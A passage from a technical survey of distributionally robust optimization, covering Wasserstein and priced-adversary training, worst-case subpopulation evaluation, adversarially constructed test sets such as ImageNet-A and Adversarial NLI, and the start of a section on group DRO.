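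Each training step searches for a damaging $x_i'$ and then updates the model as if it were ordinary training data. The quickest search is the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. These small shifts can add up to a large increase in loss. For example, if the gradient on a 28-by-28 image has an average size of 0.05 per pixel, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 raises the loss by about $784\times0.1\times0.05\approx3.9$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and moves the input back into the allowed region whenever it leaves.

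Neither search is certain to find the worst input. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type of network, so no known method can find it efficiently in every case. A model that withstands PGD may still fail on an input that PGD missed.

### Measuring how far probability moves

To turn one distribution $P$ into another distribution $Q$, we can carry probability from some outcomes to others. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much to carry from each outcome $z$ to each outcome $z'$. If $c(z,z')$ is the cost of carrying one unit, the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

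$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

When the cost is $d^p$, the $p$-th root of the result is the $p$-Wasserstein distance, $W_p$. Long moves dominate the average as $p$ grows, and in the limit $W_\infty$ is the longest distance that any probability has to move. Suppose $P$ puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, while $Q$ puts all of it at 1. Half the probability must move a distance of 1, so $W_1=0.5$, $W_2\approx0.71$ and $W_\infty=1$. In classification, label changes usually have infinite cost, so only the inputs move.

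Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that the adversarial training objective is a worst case over a $W_\infty$ ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon}\ell\big(\theta;(x',y)\big)\Big]=\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because moving every example to its own worst input within $\epsilon$ moves no probability farther than $\epsilon$, so the resulting distribution is in the ball. The right side cannot exceed the left, because in any distribution in the ball, each bit of probability moved at most $\epsilon$ from some example, so its loss is no higher than the worst loss within $\epsilon$ of that example.

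For finite $p$, the $W_p$ ball of the same radius contains all of these distributions and others, so its worst-case loss is at least as high. Staib and Jegelka see a possible benefit for new data. If the true distribution lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the training set, a low worst-case loss at radius $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$ guarantees a low loss on new examples that an attacker alters by up to $\epsilon_2$. To use this guarantee, developers need a value for $\epsilon_1$, which they rarely know.

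### Four points and two kinds of budget

In this example, a classifier labels four equally weighted points correctly. The points lie at distances 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 from the decision boundary, and a point counts as an error once it reaches the boundary.

If the adversary may move each point by up to 0.3, only the nearest of the four can reach the boundary, so the error is 25%. The budget for the other three has no effect on the error.

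Now suppose the average movement may not exceed 0.3. Each point carries a quarter of the probability, so moving the nearest one adds $0.25\times0.2=0.05$ to the average and moving the next adds $0.25\times0.5=0.125$. That leaves 0.125. Moving all of the third point would add 0.25, so the adversary splits it and moves half. The error is $25\%+25\%+12.5\%=62.5\%$. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that this greedy procedure is always optimal, because the task is a fractional knapsack problem. Every unit of probability moved adds the same amount to the error, so the adversary moves the nearest first.

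The model classifies all four points correctly, so reweighting them gives 0% error at any budget. Reweighting could still raise a loss such as cross-entropy by putting more weight on the point closest to the decision boundary.

Which model is better can depend on the type of movement budget. A second classifier might leave all four points at a distance of 0.35 from its boundary. With a budget of 0.3 per point, it makes no errors, while the original classifier has an error of 25%. With an average budget of 0.3, the adversary can push $0.3/0.35\approx86\%$ of the probability across the second classifier's boundary, compared with 62.5% for the original. A distance of 0.35 is enough when no point can move more than 0.3, but an average budget lets the adversary leave some of the probability in place and move the rest the full 0.35.

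With a small enough average budget, the second classifier again has the lower error. At 0.02, the adversary can move only part of the nearest point's weight, and the errors are 10% for the original classifier and about 6% for the second. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove more generally that when the budget is below a threshold, the robust classifier is the one that makes the fewest training errors and, among those, keeps the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest correct point. The per-point objective doesn't guarantee this, because every classifier that keeps all the points on the correct side and farther than $\epsilon$ from the boundary has zero worst-case error.

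For larger radii, the robust classifier maximizes the average distance to the boundary over the closest fraction of points. This is the CVaR of the previous section, applied to distances instead of losses. In the four-point example, the closest 62.5% of the probability lies at an average distance of 0.48, and $0.625\times0.48$ equals the budget of 0.3.

Mislabeled points do less harm here than under reweighting if the adversary tries to raise the error rate. When the model's prediction disagrees with an incorrect label, the point already counts as one error and can't count for more, so the adversary gains nothing by moving it. For linear classifiers, Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the objective becomes a penalty on the size of the weights plus a loss capped at 1 per point. In their tests, this objective withstood mislabeled points better than the hinge loss, a standard alternative that keeps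 growing the farther a point lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

Raising $p$ moves continuously from an average budget to a per-point budget. With the radius fixed at 0.3, the worst-case error on the four points falls from 62.5% at $p=1$ to about 52% at $p=2$, 37% at $p=4$ and 28% at $p=7$, and it approaches 25% as $p$ grows further. Staib and Jegelka saw the same convergence in neural networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their algorithm stores a separate budget for each training image, and as $p$ increased, those budgets clustered around 0.1, the common budget that ordinary adversarial training would have used.

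When they attacked the trained networks with iterated gradient steps, plain adversarial training with iterated steps had the lowest error, ahead of all the Wasserstein methods, so training against a stronger adversary did not produce a more robust model. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the best solution, or that resisting the stronger adversary may have made the model less robust to per-point attacks. The test attacks also had the same kind of budget as the attacks used in plain adversarial training.

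Bai (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, used the uneven budget to test networks, with attacks that include the fast gradient sign method and PGD as special cases. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, then fine-tuned models against such attacks, starting from networks in RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist adversarial examples. Fine-tuning improved the models' resistance to uneven attacks and kept their resistance to per-point attacks. The gains were smaller for models already trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, although fine-tuning on the original 50,000 images sometimes improved these too.

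### Putting a price on movement

For a deep network, nobody can reliably solve the Wasserstein problem at a radius chosen in advance. Sinha and colleagues charge the adversary a price $\gamma$ per unit of movement instead, much as the KL adversary in the previous section paid $\lambda$ per unit of divergence. Each example's loss gives way to a surrogate:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

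The adversary moves the original example $z_0$ to the point where the loss minus a penalty for the move is highest. The penalty depends on $c$, which is usually the squared Euclidean distance between the two points.

Two equations connect the surrogate to DRO:

$$\sup_{Q}\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]-\gamma W_c(Q,P)\big\}=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)\big],$$

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)\big]\Big\}.$$

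The upper equation splits a search over all distributions into a separate search for each example. With a shared budget, moving one example leaves less for the others, but with a fixed penalty for movement, moving one example doesn't affect the others. The lower equation recovers the problem with a fixed radius $\rho$ by choosing the best penalty.

We can check this on the four points with the error-rate version that Ho-Nguyen and Wright use. Pushing a point across the boundary gains 1 and incurs a penalty of $\gamma$ times its distance $d$, so its surrogate is $\max(0,\,1-\gamma d)$. At $\gamma=1$, the four values are 0.8, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 0.325. Adding $\gamma\rho=0.3$ gives 0.625, the same 62.5% as before. For the point at distance 1, the gain equals the penalty, which is why the adversary can move half of it. Other values of $\gamma$ give valid but looser bounds, such as 0.75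 at $\gamma=2$ and 0.69 at $\gamma=0.5$.

Penalizing movement also makes the adversary's search tractable. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement, and the slope of the transport cost changes by at least 1. If $\gamma$ is larger than $L$, the curvature of the penalty, which is $\gamma$ times the transport cost, outweighs any upward curvature of the loss. The adversary's objective then has a single peak, which gradient ascent reaches quickly.

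Suppose the loss is $z^2/2$, for which $L=1$, and the adversary starts at 1 and incurs a penalty of $\gamma(z-1)^2/2$ for moving to $z$. When $\gamma>1$, the loss minus the penalty peaks at $z=\gamma/(\gamma-1)$, which is 1.1 for $\gamma=11$ and 2 for $\gamma=2$. When $\gamma\le 1$, there is no peak, because the loss outgrows the penalty and the adversary gains by moving ever farther. The search is therefore easy when the moves are small, and a model trained with a large $\gamma$ has only been trained against a weak adversary.

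The slope of a ReLU network can jump, so it has no finite $L$. Sinha and colleagues instead use exponential linear units (ELUs), which are similar but smooth.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example $z_0$.
2. Starting from $z_0$, use gradient ascent to find a point $\hat z$ that nearly maximizes $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$.
3. Treat $\hat z$ as fixed and move the parameters downhill on its loss: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat z)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

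The third step can ignore the adversary's reaction for the same reason as in reweighting. In the experiments, the ascent took 15 steps, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training. If $\gamma>L$, the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero at the same rate as ordinary training, apart from a fixed error from stopping the ascent early. For a neural network, such a point may not be the best solution.

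### What the certificate covers

After training, the same quantities give an upper bound on the loss under shifts. With high probability over the draw of the training set, for every radius $\rho$ at once,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+e_n,$$

where $P$ is now the true source of the data and $e_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The bound is tightest when $\rho$ equals the average cost of the moves the adversary made on the training set. At that radius, the terms before $e_n$ add up to the average loss on the altered training examples, which developers can compute directly.

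The weak part of the bound is $e_n$, which grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that it can be too large for deep networks in security-critical use, and they left it out when they plotted the certificate. Developers can avoid $e_n$ by computing the bound on a set of test examples, but the result then covers only shifts of those examples. In both cases, the ascent has to find the global maximum. If it stops at a lower local maximum, it underestimates the surrogate, and the computed value is no longer an upper bound.

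Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, consider the smoothness conditions prohibitive for certifying deep networks. They let the adversary move the network's representation of an image just before the final classification layer, instead of the image itself. The search then involves only that last layer and is easy even for ReLU networks. Each network has its own arbitrary scale for these representations, so they use the distance to the nearest misclassified points as the unit.

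Their certificate differs from a bound on image changes because some representations in the ball may correspond to no real image. Distance is also a poor guide to typical performance. One model they tested had accuracies between 75% and 90% on different unseen environments at the same distance from the training data. The certificate bounds the worst-case loss at each distance, and for existing methods this bound was far above the loss that Mehra and colleagues measured on test environments.

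### How well the priced adversary worked

Sinha and colleagues started with points in a plane, where the correct boundary was a circle and about 70% of the points lay inside it. ERM and the fast gradient method produced lopsided boundaries. Their method with smooth units produced a symmetric boundary, pushed outward to protect the more numerous inner points. With ReLUs, its boundary was also uneven.

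On MNIST, all the methods compared, including ERM, correctly classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits, so adversarial training lost almost no accuracy on them. The penalty coefficient was about 0.37, and 98% of the training images met the single-peak condition. Under PGD attacks, every form of adversarial training beat ERM, and the penalty method did best, both against 2-norm attacks like those used in training and against infinity-norm attacks. When an attack became strong enough to make the penalty method misclassify a digit, the altered image usually looked to a person like the digit the model predicted.

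These advantages depended on small attacks. When they halved the penalty, more than 10% of the training images lost the single-peak condition, and the methods became hard to tell apart. Against large infinity-norm attacks, their method did worse than networks trained for that norm. The dependence on small attacks may also explain why the method did poorly in Staib and Jegelka's comparison. That comparison used a penalty of 0.001, the best of nine values tried, which is hundreds of times lower than 0.37 and well outside the range where the guarantees apply.

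The last experiment tested robustness to a change in the environment rather than to an attack. A controller had to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart for up to 400 time steps. During training, the adversary nudged the pole's simulated state in the direction that lowered the reward. Sinha and colleagues then changed the physics, doubling or halving the pole's mass and length and making gravity five times stronger or weaker.

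| Environment | Ordinary training (steps) | Robust training (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both controllers reached 400 in the three easier environments. The improvement is large, even though nobody had trained the controller on heavy poles or strong gravity. But altered physics causes small errors in the predicted state at each step, which is close to what the adversary did during training. The shifts caused by a new hospital or camera may not resemble the adversary's changes so closely. A later section examines whether adversarial training helps with natural shifts in images.

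### The two adversaries side by side

| | Reweighting | Moving inputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary may change | How much each existing example counts | The input of each example, usually not its label |
| Can it reach new inputs? | No | Yes, within the budget |
| Budget | An f-divergence radius or a cap on the weights | A largest distance for each example, or an average distance |
| What the inner step computes | New weights, from a formula or bisection | New inputs, by gradient ascent on the loss |
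| Error in the four-point example | 0% | 25% with 0.3 per point, 62.5% with 0.3 on average |
| Failures it misses | Kinds of input absent from the training data | New proportions of dissimilar groups, and changes larger than the budget |

If the budget limits only the average movement, an adversary that moves images could in principle also reweight them. With an average movement of 0.3, it could move 1% of the probability a distance of 30 and leave the rest in place. That might be far enough to replace an adult's X-ray with a child's X-ray that has the same diagnosis, which amounts to reweighting. In practice, gradient ascent starts at each image and follows the local gradient of the loss, so it is unlikely to make such large jumps.

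### Searching for a whole distribution

The methods so far find a new location for each training example separately. In *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead train a neural network that moves the entire distribution. Their method, FlowDRO, uses a flow model, which moves every input along a smooth, reversible path. They train the model to raise the classifier's loss and penalize the squared distance that inputs travel. Once trained, the model can alter new images without a new search for each one.

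They tested FlowDRO on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 87.0% accuracy on clean images. When each attack changed the images by the same average squared amount, accuracy fell to 61.4% under a 2-norm PGD attack, 41.6% under an infinity-norm PGD attack and 24.2% under FlowDRO. They also trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of classes. Those trained against the flow withstood strong PGD attacks clearly better than those trained with the method of Sinha and colleagues, but the gap was smaller under weak attacks.

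The 24.2% is harder to interpret than the PGD results. The flow changed a compressed description of each image, 192 numbers that another network turned back into a picture, rather than changing pixels directly. Xu and colleagues say that this changes the content of images in more meaningful ways, and in an experiment with handwritten digits, their flow turned a 0 into an 8. If the recorded label is still 0, a classifier that correctly answers "8" is counted as wrong. Their figures measure robustness only to the extent that the altered images still show the original object.

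Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, try to keep the adversary's data realistic by changing the ambiguity set. A diffusion model learns to generate data by removing noise step by step, and its training loss measures how well it recovers real examples to which noise has been added. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that the diffusion model can generate while this loss on the real data stays below a budget. The adversary adjusts the diffusion model's parameters to produce data on which the predictor does badly, with a penalty that rises when the loss exceeds the budget. The predictor then trains on the generated data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) extends the method to other generative models.

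The budget bounds a KL divergence, up to constants, but in the opposite direction from the KL ball of the previous section. This divergence averages over the real data, so it penalizes a generator for failing to produce real cases and does not forbid new ones. Suppose a generator reproduces the real distribution 90% of the time and produces entirely new cases the other 10%. The divergence is $\log(1/0.9)\approx0.105$, whatever the new cases are. The previous section's KL ball would exclude this generator at any radius. But the bound alone would allow the new cases to be nonsense, so whether they are realistic depends on what the generator learned from the data.

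In the papers' main test, a model forecast the carbon intensity of electricity. It trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and the test data came from earlier years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. These are the average squared errors over 14 test sets:

| Method | Average error | Error on the worst test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |
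| Wasserstein DRO | 0.0342 | 0.0879 |
| KL DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
| Extra data from a diffusion model, no adversary | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| Generative ambiguity set | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |

The generative set had the lowest error on every test set. However, adding generated data without an adversary achieved more than half of the improvement in average error and beat both traditional forms of DRO. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a good generator, and the rest from the adversary. The 2025 and 2026 papers report identical averages for the method, so the later paper does not independently replicate this test.

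The search for the worst case can miss test distributions that the generator can't produce. The 2026 paper bounds the resulting error under two assumptions. Suppose that for every possible test distribution, the generator can produce some distribution within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of it. If the loss also changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of change in the input, the generator's limits add at most $L_x\Gamma$ to the error in finding the worst case. This bound is reassuring only if $\Gamma$ is small, and nobody can measure $\Gamma$ without knowing the possible test distributions. For example, a generator trained on daytime photographs may be unable to produce a night scene at any budget. Such a gap is harder to notice than one in a training set, because a developer can look through the training examples but can't list everything a generator is unable to make.

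The electricity results are consistent with such gaps. With the generative set, error was 73% lower than with ordinary training on Queensland's 2021 data but only 46% lower on its 2023 data, even though the 2023 data were closer to the training data in Wasserstein distance. Perhaps the generator could reproduce 2021 conditions but not 2023 conditions, although the 2023 data may have been harder to forecast.

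## Testing a finished model against the worst distribution

Training against an adversary means finding a new worst case after every update. Testing a finished model is easier because the model is fixed, so the worst case has to be found only once. The tester needs only the model's losses on a set of fresh examples and doesn't have to know how the model works.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

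In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia ask the tester to choose some attributes, such as age and region, and a minimum size $\alpha$. Write $u$ for the attributes of one case and $\mu(u)=\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid u]$ for the expected loss on cases with those attributes. A distribution $Q$ of attributes counts as a subpopulation if the full distribution $P$ is a mixture

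$$P=a\,Q+(1-a)\,Q'\quad\text{with}\quad a\ge\alpha,$$

where $Q'$ describes everyone else. The worst-case score is the highest average of $\mu(u)$ under any such $Q$. This is the CVaR from the section on reweighting, applied to expected losses instead of the losses on single examples.

In the hypothetical hospital from the first section, 10% of patients are children, and model A errs on 40% of children and 2% of adults. If age group is the only attribute, the worst tenth of patients is all the children, and the error is 40%. The worst fifth is half children and half adults, and the error is 21%. At $\alpha=1$ the score covers all patients, so it equals the average error, 5.8%.

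The tester can also fix a tolerable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the model stays within it. If the hospital tolerates a 10% error, this $\alpha$ is 47.5% for model A, so the model exceeds the limit on some groups just under that size. Model B, which errs on 10% of children and 6% of adults, stays within the limit at every size.

### Estimating the score

Nobody observes $\mu(u)$, because each case supplies only one loss. The method therefore has two stages, with a correction:

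1. On one part of the data, train an auxiliary model to predict the loss from the attributes.
2. On the rest, average the highest fraction $\alpha$ of its predictions.
3. Within that fraction, compute the average difference between the actual and predicted losses, and add it to the result.
4. Swap the parts, repeat, and average the estimates.

To see why the third step matters, suppose the true expected loss is 10% for everyone, but chance patterns lead the auxiliary model to predict 15% for half the cases and 5% for the others. At $\alpha=0.5$, the second step gives 15%. The selected cases have an average loss of 10%, so the third step subtracts 5 points. The original 2021 version lacked this correction. With it, the estimation error shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ even if the auxiliary model's error shrinks more slowly.

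The corrected estimate is essentially the actual average loss on the cases that the auxiliary model ranks as worst. Apart from sampling noise, it can't exceed the true worst-case loss, but it can be too low if the auxiliary model misses a group on which the tested model performs poorly. A low estimate therefore doesn't prove that the tested model is robust.

### Which attributes the adversary may use

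Suppose a random 10% of the recorded labels are wrong and the model always gives the correct answer, so its measured error is 10%. An adversary that can pick cases by both input and label can select the mislabeled tenth of the data, where the measured error is 100%. If the adversary can pick only by input, it can't raise the error above 10% at any $\alpha$, because every input has the same chance of a wrong label.

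Both scores are for the same model on the same data. The auxiliary model must make its predictions on new cases, because on its own training cases it could memorize which ones had high losses and reproduce the 100% figure.

Label noise that varies with the input is harder to handle. If 30% of the labels on blurry X-rays are wrong, an adversary that chooses by input will select those X-rays, even though no model could score better on them. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) raises this problem for patient groups. The best achievable score can differ between groups, so the group with the worst score may not be the one a better model would help most.

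Li, Namkoong and Xia tested models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. They let the adversary use every input feature to choose the worst group, which could be as small as 5% of patients, about the share of the smallest racial group among those aged 50 or over. A linear model did about as well as three alternatives at every group size, which supports using the linear model because it is the simplest. But on the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average.

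They also compared four classifiers of land use in satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy on images taken up to 2013. The attributes were each image's location, date, cloudiness and similar information, with and without the true class. On average loss, the best was a network trained with a penalty for features whose relation to the label differs between environments. The worst-case scores instead favored a model based on CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. Images from 2016 to 2018 then showed how the models did later:

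| Model | Average loss, up to 2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Loss on African images, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on CLIP | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet with invariance penalty | 2.44 | 2.94 | 4.46 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 3.50 | 5.41 |
| Dual Path Network | 2.75 | 3.55 | 5.61 |

Choosing by worst-case score gave the right model without using any later images. This is useful evidence, but it comes from one dataset and four models. The score didn't guarantee this result, because later images can differ from earlier ones in ways that reweighting can't reproduce.

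### Letting only one part of the distribution change

An adversary that picks patients freely may change their ages, illnesses and treatment all at once. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester hold some of these fixed. The tester sorts the variables into those whose distribution must stay the same, $s$, those that may change, $w$, and the rest, $v$. The data distribution then factors as

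$$p(s)\,p(w\mid s)\,p(v\mid w,s),$$

and the adversary may replace only the middle factor. To do so, it selects the same fraction $\alpha$ of cases at every value of $s$. If $s$ is age group, for example, the adversary must keep a fifth of the adults and a fifth of the children, so it can't raise the share of children.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that was trained on emergency visits to one hospital. Doctors order one lab test mostly when they suspect illness, so the order itself is evidence of illness, but hospitals differ in how freely they order it. The researchers held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of tests vary.

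The first hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients. A second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%, which was also the rate in the first hospital's worst 39% subsample. The model was less accurate at the second hospital, and its accuracy there roughly matched the estimate for that subsample. The estimate is only a lower bound on accuracy, so the close match may be partly luck.

As the subsamples got smaller, the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened. This suggests that the model will do worse at hospitals that test nearly everyone, a risk users should be warned about. In every subsample, the model was still more accurate than qSOFA, a simple warning score already in clinical use. Comparing a model with an existing standard on the same patients partly addresses the problem that some groups are hard for any model.

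Li, Namkoong and Xia dispute the proof behind this estimator. They argue that the estimator does not properly correct for errors in the auxiliary models, which would make its confidence intervals unreliable.

### Searching a family of plausible shifts

The worst distribution can be unrealistic even when some variables are held fixed. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the subsample is smaller than 27% of the data, the adversary can keep only healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not, which is a pattern no hospital follows.

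One method describes each shift by a few numbers, $\delta$, added to the log-odds of an event. In one example, the log-odds of being tested are about 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. Subtracting 1 for the sick and adding 1 for the healthy brings both to about 0, a 50% chance, so whether a patient was tested no longer indicates illness. This shift is $\delta=(-1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The evaluator limits the length of $\delta$ and looks for the most harmful shift within that limit.

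Every such shift is a reweighting of the original data, but a search over the weights is difficult and can be misled by a few heavily weighted cases. Thams and colleagues use a quadratic approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The slope $g$ and curvature $H$ come from how the loss varies with the shifting variables in the original data. An efficient algorithm can then find the maximum over all $\delta$ up to the chosen length. The approximation is less reliable for larger shifts.

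They tried this on a classifier that predicted gender from computer-generated faces, where they could generate new faces under any shift and check the result. The shifts had 31 parameters, covering attributes such as baldness and lipstick, and a maximum length of 2. Average accuracy fell from 91.2% to 87.4%. In a typical worst shift, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same length reduced accuracy as much as this shift did.

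Searching over weights directly predicted an accuracy of 82.1% under the shift it chose, but the actual accuracy was 88.9%, so the search had mostly fit noise in the sample. The quadratic method predicted 86.3% for its own shifts, close to the actual 87.4%.

At a maximum shift length of 8, the average drop in accuracy was 23%. Even with a higher limit, the family of shifts leaves out some changes. It can make bald women more common, but it can't represent a new camera that makes every face look different. Thams and colleagues warn that a good worst-case score creates false confidence if the specified shifts omit important real ones.

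### Test sets built from a model's mistakes

Another approach is to collect hard cases directly. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 gets wrong. For dragonflies, for instance, they began with 81,413 photographs. They removed the ones that ResNet-50 could handle, which left 8,925, then limited how often each kind of mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and finally chose 80 clear ones by hand. The full set has 7,500 images in 200 classes. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of them right, compared with about 90% on ordinary images of the same classes.

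This test uses the adversary that selects examples by both input and label, and people then remove the mislabeled ones. The 2.17% accuracy is a poor measure of how often ResNet-50 fails in practice, because the selection removed nearly all the examples it classified correctly.

ImageNet-A is no longer hard for the best image models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that a simple classifier reached 89.0% on it with features from Meta's Perception Encoder and 86.9% with DINOv3's own features. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Current models still lose accuracy under some other shifts. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, in familiar and shifted versions. GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% to 80.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. These scores are for one fixed shift, so a search for the worst shift might find lower ones.

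Selecting cases against one model also makes comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose two models each err on 10% of cases and share half of their errors. On a test set made from all of the first model's errors, the first scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall.

Adversarial NLI shows the same effect with real models. Its task is to judge whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to write statements that a language model would misjudge, and had other people check the labels. The model was BERT in the first round and stronger RoBERTa models in the next two. Here are the accuracies of a BERT and a RoBERTa trained on the same standard data:

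| Test set | Model the writers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, a standard test | None | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Round 1 | BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher on the standard test. Its lead is far larger on round 1 but reverses on rounds 2 and 3. Random guessing would score 33%. In 2021, only the largest model in the newer DeBERTa family scored above chance on the last two rounds. All these models are long out of date, so their scores are not evidence that the set is hard for current models.

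Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this bias with 18 language models. They used each model to filter easy examples out of four standard tests, then ranked all 18 on the remaining examples. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all the models. But the rankings changed with the choice of filter, and all but the weakest models fell several places on the test filtered with their own pretrained version. Some of the changes in rank were probably due to chance, since filtering with the strongest model left every model below 45% on MNLI, where small differences can change the order.

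Stronger filters also kept more examples on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these may be genuinely difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, as in the label-noise example. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never judging a set's difficulty by the performance of the model used to build it.

### What a worst-case score supports

A worst-case score supports claims only about the set of distributions it was computed over. For the sepsis model, that set covers hospitals with the same mix of patients and a limited change in who gets tested. It doesn't cover intensive care, because some events there never appear in emergency data.

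The claim is also less precise for smaller groups. With 10,000 test cases, the worst 5% contains 500 and the worst 1% contains 100. If the error rate in each is around 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points for the larger group and 10 for the smaller, compared with 1 point for the same rate on all 10,000. These margins assume that the tester has found the right cases. Li, Namkoong and Xia's error bounds also allow for mistakes in finding them. These bounds grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so they are four times as wide for the worst 5% as for the worst 20%.

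A wider set of distributions makes the claim safer but less informative. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) measures this trade-off in a simulation that applies a medical study's results to a new population. Intervals that ignored a possible shift in outcomes had an average width of 0.8 and contained the true effect in 70% of runs. Allowing for a limited shift doubled the width to 1.6 and raised coverage to 98%. A very conservative worst-case bound always contained the true effect, but its width was 14.6.

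A tester who doesn't know how large a shift to allow for can look for the smallest shift that could change the decision. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) does this for surveys in which language models stand in for consumers. It increases the possible gap between simulated and real answers until the survey's conclusion could reverse, then checks whether a gap of that size is plausible, which still takes outside knowledge. If the tester has samples from the new environment, they can measure the shift instead, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does to bound a model's error there.

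## Training for the worst of several known groups

Developers often know in advance which groups a model is likely to fail, such as the children in the hypothetical hospital. They can record the group of each training example and train directly for the worst group, using a method called group DRO. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made group DRO practical for large neural networks but found that it could also fail completely on such networks.

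### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Suppose the training data come from $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of them, $\sum_g q_gP_g$, where the shares $q_g$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The expected loss on a mixture is $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$, where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and the adversary can reach that term by giving one group all the weight:

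$$\max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)=\max_{g}L_g(\theta).$$

For model A in the hospital, the worst mixture consists only of children, so the model's worst-case error is 40%. The share of any group may rise to 100%, but the mix of cases within each group stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues chose this set of mixtures because an f-divergence ball large enough to allow such big shifts would also contain many implausible ones. The set excludes shifts inside a group and shifts to a new kind of group, which a later section covers.

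### The algorithm

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group currently had the highest loss, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Theirs gives every group a weight and adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the average loss $L_g$ of each group.
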